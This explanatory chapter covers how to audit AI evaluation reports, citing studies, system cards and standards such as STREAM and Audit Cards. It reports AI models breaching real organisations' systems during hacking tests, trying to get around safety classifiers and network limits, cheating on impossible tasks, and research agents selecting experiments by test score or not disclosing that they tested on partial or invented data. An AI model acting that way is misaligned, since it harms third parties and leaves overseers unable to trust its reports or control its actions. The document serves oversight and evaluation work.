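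Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested descriptions of language models on 162 participants. Each participant saw a page introducing a model, with its name, release year and ratings for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a stronger one from the same company for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. They then used the real model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent humorous acronyms.

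Before starting the three tasks, participants who had seen a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who had seen a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description. GPT-5 scored that work, and its scores on a sample agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

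The description changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages than those who expected a weaker one, and their final answers were about twice as similar to the model's wording.

With 54 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a small effect on quality. Morabito and colleagues report that impressions varied with whether the model had met expectations, but not with the quality of the work. Impressions and met expectations are both the participants' own ratings from the same session, so some link between them is to be expected.

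The paper then extends its result to "the preference data driving public leaderboards". It says these data measure the management of expectations at least as much as they measure the model. The experiment doesn't support that for Chatbot Arena, where voters don't know which models they are comparing. The finding applies more directly to customer surveys and trials in which people know which product they are using.

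## Reports on dangerous capabilities and safety

Most producers want a high score, but a developer that tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon may want a low one. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that crosses the "high" capability threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that crosses the "critical" threshold needs them even during development. A score just below a threshold lets the company avoid adding the safeguards required above it. Carmakers have a similar reason to want low readings in emissions tests, and Volkswagen manipulated its results.

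A company has less incentive to want a low score once it has the safeguards anyway. Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and protects them accordingly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less if the mitigations are already in place. The incentive then applies to the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

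### How a dangerous ability can go unnoticed

A tester who elicits a model's performance poorly will understate its dangerous abilities as well as its useful ones. According to Samadi, OpenAI's framework treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better method.

A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not reach CB-2, partly because of weaknesses such as unproductive checking of its own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no smart user would let the model idle for eight hours in a $10,000 study without stepping in. A mistake that only a specialist would notice is good evidence that the team still needs one. Idling seems to be a mistake that any attentive person could notice and correct,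 so it is probably poor evidence of that need.

Refusals can also lower a score. Suppose Tern can correctly answer 60% of a set of virology questions, but refuses 70% of the set after safety training. If the refusals are spread evenly and the grader counts them as wrong answers, Tern scores 0.3 × 60% = 18%. That score describes the product only until someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. Anthropic states that the tests in its Opus 5 card include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, so an auditor has to check the conditions of each test.

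Small tests can make a dangerous model look safe. If Tern scores 50% on 40 questions and experts score 60%, Norvane can truthfully write that Tern scored below the experts. But Tern's margin of error is 15.5 points, so its true score could be as high as 65.5%. A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To check a claim that a model is safe, the auditor should compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold.

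Without a human comparison, readers can't tell whether a score of 50% is alarming. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some reports omit the comparison even when it is highly relevant, and that others call a model "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. A fair comparison also requires that the people took the same test as the model. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but human scores from the old version would no longer be a fair baseline. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 55% on multiple choice, but only 40% on open-ended questions. If people had scored 50% on the multiple-choice version, the model would look better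 than them on multiple choice and worse on open-ended questions.

A threshold also needs a decision rule, which states in advance what result would count as crossing it. Samadi notes that Anthropic admits in its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations would be decisive, and instead requires a strong argument. That is reasonable while tests go out of date so quickly, but it leaves outsiders with no rule to check the decision against. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that in February 2026 Anthropic could no longer use its usual methods to rule out that a model had crossed one threshold for automated AI research, and relied on a survey of its employees. Saturation is a minor problem for benchmarks in a launch post but a serious one here, because a saturated test can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

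A single risk label can hide different findings. Samadi's main example is the system card for GPT-4o, in which OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "medium". The model's voice was low risk by OpenAI's preregistered thresholds, while its text "marginally" crossed from low to medium. Using the higher rating is cautious, and OpenAI explained the difference below the label. But if a later model's voice reached medium and its text rose to just short of high, the label would still be "medium", and readers who saw only the label would miss the increase.

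### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist for reports on dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues, who work at organisations including METR and SecureBio, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 questions in six groups.

| Group | What the producer should report |
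|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger that the test concerns, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with a response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading criteria were made and checked, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used |
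| Model performance | Representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they performed, or why there were none and what replaces them |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, near-term predictions, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

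Some of the questions are alternatives. For example, 23 of them apply to a test with a human baseline and a language model as grader. A third party can score a report by looking for the answers for each test, though they can apply the last group of questions once to the whole report.

Suppose Norvane writes: "Tern scored 34% on 120 multiple-choice virology questions, well below expert level, so we consider the risk low." This gives the number and type of questions, a score and a conclusion, but not the model version, the safeguards, the elicitation method, the number of runs, who the experts were or what score would have worried Norvane. A better report might read: "We tested the release version with refusals removed, over five runs. It averaged 34%, plus or minus 8.5 points. Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 58% in the same format, with web access and two hours each. We had decided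 in advance to run further tests if the upper end of the interval reached 50%."

McCaslin and colleagues find that companies often omit such basic details, publish results from private tests with little documentation, or modify public benchmarks without clearly explaining how. They mention Anthropic's controlled trial of whether Claude 4 helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. They write that such a trial can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine the method.

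Some details could help an attacker. For these, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. (Audit Cards, a related proposal, cover the resources and independent review behind an evaluation.)

STREAM is designed to measure the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could get full marks for describing a weak test, but readers could then see that the test was weak.

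### Capability gains presented as safety gains

Safetywashing means presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety. For instance, a more capable model tends to make fewer factual mistakes, so its score on a truthfulness test may rise even if its developer did nothing to make it more honest.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks follow their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Across dozens of models, they found that scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capabilities.

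A small invented example shows how the method works.

| Model | General capability | Truthfulness test | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52% | 70% |
| B | 50 | 58% | 61% |
| C | 60 | 56% | 74% |
| D | 70 | 67% | 66% |
| E | 80 | 72% | 68% |

The auditor ranks the models on capability and on each safety test. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is

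ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. For resistance to pressure, the sum is 22 and ρ is −0.1. Suppose Norvane releases a model with a capability of 90 that scores 76% on truthfulness, and calls it "our most truthful model yet". The claim is true, but a straight line fitted to the five earlier models already predicts 76% at that capability, so the score is no evidence that any special work on truthfulness succeeded.

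Users still benefit from a model that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the cause. The correlation matters when a company wants credit for safety research, or argues that safety is keeping pace with capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would also have one. Their results describe the chat models and benchmarks of 2024, and the correlations may have changed as developers trained their models differently.

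The same question arises with Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which tests its models in thousands of simulated scenarios. In July 2026, Opus 5 had the best results so far, and in September *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the new model had done better still. Capability alone probably doesn't explain the July result, because Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on a variety of alignment tests although it was weaker at cyberattacks and only comparable at AI research. An auditor would need scores for many more models to estimate how much capability contributes.

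### The wording of the Claude Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 has to assess whether AI is now greatly speeding up the company's own research. It reports that Anthropic's own measurements give no sign that AI has doubled the speed of development for a sustained period. A doubling is easier to check than the "dramatic" acceleration mentioned in the summary of the July card, but research could run 1.8 times as fast as before, or 2.5 times as fast for a month, without counting as a sustained doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Someone who reads only that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold could easily conclude that the effect is small.

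Anthropic had just updated its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons when it published its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The report gives each change its own section, so the changes are easy to find. An auditor should apply the old and new wording of each threshold to the same model and check whether the conclusion changes.

The card adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its capability tests, used five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary. It stated that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The phrase "consistent with" is therefore accurate, but it would have been inaccurate to write that METR confirmed the determination.

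METR later got much more access, which it describes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe which ones mattered. Readers know how much evidence was removed, but they can't check the reasoning that relied on it.

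On novel weapons, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which it had judged to be below CB-2. On its own, this argument would let a series of small improvements carry the models past the threshold without any single one looking important. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, which is better evidence because it concerns the ability itself.

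The card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low". In July, Anthropic had rated it "very low" for Opus 5. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The explanation is useful, but neither label comes with a number. Mowshowitz quotes the July rating more fully as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". So the risk had already risen once without a change in the label. Even a rough range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", would let readers see such a rise.

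Anthropic reports bad results in the card's summary. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

### Anthropic's index of automated research

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this R&D Automation Index on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

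Anthropic chose which work to include and used its own models to rate it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. It also said that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured.

Rating errors could inflate the index. Suppose Claude leads 20% of the work, and the rater recognises 90% of those cases but wrongly upgrades 10% of the rest. The index would then be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. But the same rater would have reported about 10% in February even if Claude had led none of the work, and Anthropic's figure was below 1%, so a constant error of this size can't explain the rise. An error that grew could explain part of it, for example if much more of the work in August was close to the border between AL3 (collaboration)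 and AL4. Outsiders could check this by rating a random sample of records from both months without knowing which month each record came from.

The result also depends on the unit of work. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, each an hour long, and the other 74 take five hours each, it leads 26% of the tasks but only 7% of the hours. The index also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude reduced that time to zero, with everything else unchanged, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual effect could be larger because Claude also helps with other work, or smaller because people have to check what it does.

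Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, strengthened the wording from "leads" to "drives", which makes it easier to forget the supervising human. She also wrote that Claude collaborates on about 90% of staff's work. Mint reported that the figure of more than 90% covers work that Claude either collaborates on or leads, so it includes the 26%.

Anthropic released safety monitoring figures at the same time, reporting that its online monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A writer can report this as "0.002%" to reassure readers or as "over 21,000 blocked actions in a month" to alarm them. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how many harmful actions the monitor missed or how many harmless ones it blocked.

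### Alarming rates from provoking scenarios

Reports of bad behaviour need the same scrutiny as reassuring ones, since an alarming result can draw attention to the evaluator. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed records of its own hacking tests. The resulting report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

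These three incidents prove that such breaches can happen, and they harmed the security of real organisations. They don't show how often Claude does this for ordinary users. Calculating a rate would require the number of test runs, and the rate would apply only to tests of hacking skill, in which a model has far more reason to break into a system than when it is editing a spreadsheet.

Anthropic reported a separate figure for ordinary work in the Opus 5 card. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). The share of long tasks affected can be much higher. If a long task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 2% of those tasks will include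 one. The figure also leaves out any attempts the monitoring missed.

Testers often use scenarios that make bad behaviour more likely, because waiting for a rare event would take too long. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document, gives a 45% rate of cheating on impossible tasks, and 12.5% with a different prompt. Cheating is the only way to pass these tasks, so estimating the rate in ordinary use also requires knowing how often users set impossible tasks. If one request in 1,000 is impossible and the model never cheats on the others, it cheats on 0.045% of all requests, or 0.0125% with the other prompt.

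At those rates, a million requests would still include 450 or 125 cases of cheating. An attacker can also create the provoking situation deliberately and repeatedly, and the rate in that situation is more relevant to that threat. A fair headline would therefore keep the condition, as in "cheated on 45% of impossible tasks".

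## How to audit a report: documents, reruns, logs and plans

An auditor cannot tell from a launch post which results the producer left out. Public documents show what else the producer could have reported, and reruns show how the scores change under other conditions. Logs, the records that software keeps of each run, show what the producer ran. A dated plan shows what the producer meant to report before it knew the results.

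A design audit can use all of this evidence in eight steps:

1. List every claim in the report's headline, summary and conclusion, with the result that supports it.
2. Reconstruct what the producer could have reported, including other benchmarks, model versions, runs and scoring rules.
3. Compare the report with the producer's plans and earlier releases, and with outside results for the same model.
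4. Rerun the important tests under reasonable alternatives, as in a multiverse analysis.
5. Read the logs, if the producer provides them.
6. Compare what readers are likely to conclude with what all the evidence supports.
7. Judge whether the difference matters.
8. Send the findings to the producer, consider its reply and correct any mistakes before publishing.

The claims come first because they determine which missing results are relevant.

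Suppose a company tests its new model against a rival on twelve benchmarks, shows only the six with the best leads, and claims in its headline that the model "beats its rival". Its leads on the six missing benchmarks are 0, 0, −3, −4, −5 and −6 points. Older launch posts name four of the six (those with leads of 0, −3, −4 and −6), and a public leaderboard has scores for both models on two of those four (−3 and −4).

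| Evidence the auditor has | Benchmarks with results | Wins, ties, losses | Average lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch post | 6 | 5, 1, 0 | +3.7 |
| Other public documents as well | 8 | 5, 1, 2 | +1.9 |
| Reruns of every benchmark named in public | 10 | 5, 2, 3 | +0.9 |
| The company's logs as well | 12 | 5, 3, 4 | +0.3 |

An auditor can halve the lead by spending a few hours with public documents. Reruns take more resources and reduce it further, but two more benchmarks appear only in the logs. A plan adds no scores, but it may show why the company reported only six of the twelve benchmarks. If the company had planned to report all twelve, it dropped half of them later. If it had planned to report only the first six because they test programming, the selection was innocent and only the headline needs correcting.

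### What public documents can recover

Reuel and colleagues automated part of this document checking in Evaluation Cards, their collection of public results. It holds 101,843 results according to the paper's abstract and 101,955 according to the main text. Because 96.5% of its entries lack at least one basic setting, an auditor can seldom repeat a published test exactly. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% have results from only one party, so an auditor usually has no second score to compare with the first.

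The true share is probably lower than 98.2%, because the collection is incomplete. For example, it lists only the developer's own score for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, although Epoch AI has run GPT-5 on that benchmark 32 times. An auditor who finds no outside result in the collection should still search for one.

When several parties report the same model on the same benchmark, the software flags scores that differ by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement that seem to conflict. They found flagged differences in 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties, but in 94 (51.9%) of 181 groups of scores that also use the same measure.

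The two rates have different denominators, although the paper treats them as equivalent. About 900 pairs have more than one reporting party, but many of them probably contain no two scores on the same measure, so the software had nothing to compare. The figures for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, support this explanation. Two or more organisations reported results for 166 models, and the software flagged only six. If the other 160 all had comparable scores, the collection would contain at least 160 unflagged groups, but it has only 87 (181 − 94). The 51.9% rate is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, although it covers few cases.

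The threshold is also the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. If it means five percentage points, two runs that differ by two problems on a 30-problem test (6.7 points) count as diverging, even though the same model could easily produce both scores. On a 10,000-question test, a four-point difference is 400 questions and almost certainly real, but it falls below the threshold. An auditor can use the flags to find scores worth examining, and should then compare each difference with its margin of error.

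Some flagged scores may belong to different models. On MMLU-Pro, the collection has two scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

The paper's figure for documentation needs similar care. The median benchmark has only 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues look for, mostly because of a gap in the collection. Much of this information comes from a separate project that automatically generates benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the collection have one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description are 93% complete and the others 11%, so the median benchmark in the collection is one without a description. A benchmark's own paper may contain much of the missing information.

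Reading the documents by hand also leaves gaps. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite its similar name, includes short, completed summary forms for three models. The form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, lists the measure for only five of 11 benchmarks, and its section on safety tests is empty.

### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

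An auditor needs only paid access to the models to rerun a public benchmark, but companies also advertise results on private tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks. An auditor can only mark such a claim as unverifiable unless the company lets an outsider run the test.

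Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with its scores. The trail would include the results of manual checks, any test requirements not stated in the tasks, and the precautions against leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also give a separate score for that part.

OpenAI had recommended the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not publish a list of the broken tasks. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% on the working ones, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have remembered the expected answers,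 or the tests may have accepted wrong ones. With a list of the broken tasks and each model's results by task, anyone could recalculate the scores without rerunning the models.

### What logs add

AI research agents make the same reporting choices as a human producer, but their software can record every step. Researchers can therefore measure how much these logs help an auditor.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, would commit four faults. The researchers invented a task to make sure that the agents hadn't seen it in training. The task was to develop a program that decides whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

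To test whether agents prefer easy benchmarks, the researchers asked them to choose four of 20 datasets. The datasets had meaningless names and came in random order, and the only clue to their difficulty was the best previous score on each. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five levels 47.1% of the time when it could see the previous scores, and 18.0% when it couldn't. Choosing easy datasets would still tend to produce high scores, but it was not selective reporting because the agent chose before running any experiments.

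The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data to catch agents that used the test answers in training. A program that has learned the true rule scores exactly 80% or 70% on the full test set, so a much higher score is suspicious. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored above the cutoff for suspicion, as did five of The AI Scientist v2's, including three that scored 100%.

Neither agent had looked at the answers. In these runs they had tested on only part of the data or on new data they had made up, and they did not always disclose this in their papers. Someone who followed a paper that left this out and reran the test would get a lower score without knowing why.

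The researchers tested whether the agents would report only the higher of two equally valid accuracy measures. One measure gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many colours, and the researchers reversed particular labels to make one of them come out lower. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or the lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was the higher one, but three runs are too few to show a preference. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead.

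The clearest fault was choosing experiments by their test scores. Both agents try several candidate experiments and then pick one to develop or report. A careful researcher makes that choice with separate validation data and uses the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates that ranked the same way on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

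| Candidate the agent picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half of the time because that candidate had the highest test score. Each percentage covers 200 trials, but these were ten repeats for each of 20 projects, which is weaker evidence than 200 separate projects. The shift is still too large to be due to chance. A paper based on such a choice can report the test score correctly without mentioning the other four candidates.

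Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit the agents' work. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. They gave the model either each project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Correct judgements, paper alone | Correct judgements, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
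| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, this auditor was right about as often as guessing would be (50%). With logs and code, it found 78.3% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because a given fault is probably present in far fewer than half of real papers. If one paper in ten has it, the auditor would correctly flag about 78 papers out of 1,000 and wrongly flag 270, so only about 22% of its flags would be right, compared with about 11% if it had only the paper. A person would still have to check every flag, but that means checking about 350 papers instead of all 1,000.

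Some of the study's figures fail a numerical check. For test data used in training, the auditor caught 83% of the faults and wrongly flagged 22% of the sound projects. That makes 161 correct judgements out of 200, or 80.5%, not the reported 80.0%. The paper also gives a p-value below one in ten million for each of the four improvements. For unsuitable benchmarks, correct judgements rose from 115 to 145 out of 200, and the test the paper names gives a p-value of about 0.002, though all four improvements remain significant.

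The experiment has other limits. The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand and altered the logs to match, and natural faults may be harder to spot. They never provided the logs and code separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A human expert might also have learned more from the papers.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper by an AI agent. It makes sense to require them with a company's launch post too, at least when a trusted outside auditor will read them. But a producer can hand over incomplete logs, and a run on another machine may not appear in them. The auditor can look for gaps in the run numbers and compare the logs with the computing bills.

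### What medicine learned from comparing reports with plans

Many countries require medical researchers to register a clinical trial in advance and list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and checked whether each had kept to its list.

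For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if there was none. One researcher listed the planned outcomes, searched the published report and its appendices for each of them, and noted any new ones. A second researcher checked the result, and a senior one repeated the whole comparison. This took one to seven hours per trial. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, because there are often good reasons for a change.

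The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary (main) outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of these 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

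The 87% counts a trial missing one minor outcome the same as a trial missing its main one, so it doesn't measure the share of trials with misleading conclusions. Only 13 trials (19%) had left out a planned primary outcome or reported it as a secondary one. An auditor of AI reports should likewise distinguish dropped main results from dropped side results.

A companion paper, *COMPare* (2019), also by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, analyses the replies from 20 of the criticised research teams. Some teams disputed which plan counts. One argued that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone analysed the data, while the auditors used the plan made before the trial began. That trial had several conflicting lists of outcomes in different places, which would have let the team choose among them later.

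Another team objected that the auditors had counted each date on which it measured depression and anxiety as a separate outcome, which produced 21 undeclared outcomes. The objection is reasonable if someone uses the total to rank trials. But the auditors also had a point, because authors who measure on many dates can emphasise the most flattering result. The same dispute would arise over an AI model scored at six effort levels.

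Goldacre and colleagues published their coding sheets for every trial, and feedback revealed two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they had reported. They also added two outcomes to their own study after it had started, and declared both.

### Preregistering an AI evaluation

Auditors rarely have a plan to compare an AI report with. The collection by Reuel and colleagues has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. They expect other systems to hold such plans, and mention PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations.

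A useful plan would identify the exact model version, the benchmarks, the harness, the reasoning budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the baselines. It would also specify the main result and the rules for dropping tasks, repeating runs and counting cheating. Norvane could have written: "We will run the release version of Tern once on all 200 bugs in the standard public harness. A bug that fails to run counts as a failure. Our main result is the share of bugs solved at the first attempt, and we will publish it whatever it is."

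A registration date is weaker evidence that a plan came before the results in an AI test than in a clinical trial. Recruiting and treating patients takes months, so a plan registered before the first patient enrolls must predate the results. But a company can run a benchmark in an afternoon, then register a plan the next morning as if it hadn't run the test yet. To prevent this, an outside body has to control something the test requires. For example, it could write new questions and release them only after the company registers its plan, or it could run the test itself.

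Companies may not want competitors to see their plans before a launch. They could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each plan, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text is altered. At launch the company would release the plan, and anyone could check that it matches the code. But a company could register ten plans and release only the one that suits its results, so the registry would have to show how many plans exist for each model and require the company to release them all.

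Developers also change their models until shortly before a launch, so a plan may need amendments. Amendments are acceptable if the developer dates and explains each one and the registry keeps the old versions. An auditor who looks only at the latest version could miss that the developer changed its main benchmark the day after the scores came in. Preregistration should not stop developers from exploring, and they can publish interesting unplanned results as long as they label them as such.

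### Reporting forms and official guidance

Producers can save auditors much of this work by disclosing the right facts. STREAM specifies what to disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for evaluations in general that focuses on the circumstances of the test. Evaluators should report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. They should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

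Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on leading models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, against these nine items. They gave 0 points for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Item | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
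| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| All nine items | 0.86 |

Only three of the 20 reports mentioned how the evaluators were selected or paid. None explained what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. The scale is coarse and the reports are fairly old. Some later reports are better, including METR's on Claude Opus 5.5, which gives the number of days of access and explains who could edit the summary.

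Rules and policies have a similar gap. Staufer and colleagues looked at 21 laws, standards and company policies. Eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest, and two called for disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* contains the advice of a Canadian government department. As a minimum, it wants evaluators to disclose:

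- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it concerns
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limitations of the results
- any conflicts of interest

The department says its advice is consistent with NIST AI 800-2, the draft US guideline on automated benchmark tests, but also applies to other kinds of evaluation.

The Canadian guidance also covers what to keep secret, such as dangerous instructions, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. Under the guidance, the public gets the least detail, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get more, and the developer may need a full account of any weaknesses. An outside auditor with only the public version can't check whether the secret questions were good, so a trusted body has to do it.

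A producer can complete a form and still mislead readers. The company with twelve benchmarks could fill in every field for the six it published, with exact settings, margins of error and conflicts of interest. Neither the Canadian minimum nor the main items of Audit Cards include a list of tests the producer ran but did not report. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report that states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why.

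### Judging the difference and hearing the producer

An auditor can find out what readers conclude from a report by showing it to people from its intended audience and questioning them before they learn about any missing results. The new model wins on five of twelve benchmarks, but most buyers who read the post with six benchmarks would probably expect it to win on a similar one that they haven't seen.

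The difference matters if it would change what a reader believes about the claim or decides to do. In this case, the average lead falls from 3.7 points to 0.3, and "beats its rival" no longer holds. If the average result on the six missing benchmarks had been a lead of 3 points instead of a deficit of 3, the overall lead would be 3.3, and the omission would hardly matter. The auditor should decide what counts as a serious difference before collecting the missing results. Almost every report leaves something out, so an auditor who decides afterwards can always find a reason to object.

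The producer may know of a good reason that the records don't show. For instance, the company might reply that two of the missing benchmarks had faulty graders and provide an email about it from before the tests. The auditor should send the producer the full findings, set a deadline for a reply and publish the reply. Dhar and colleagues propose that developers name a team to handle challenges to their claims, publish deadlines for its answers and correct any errors it confirms.

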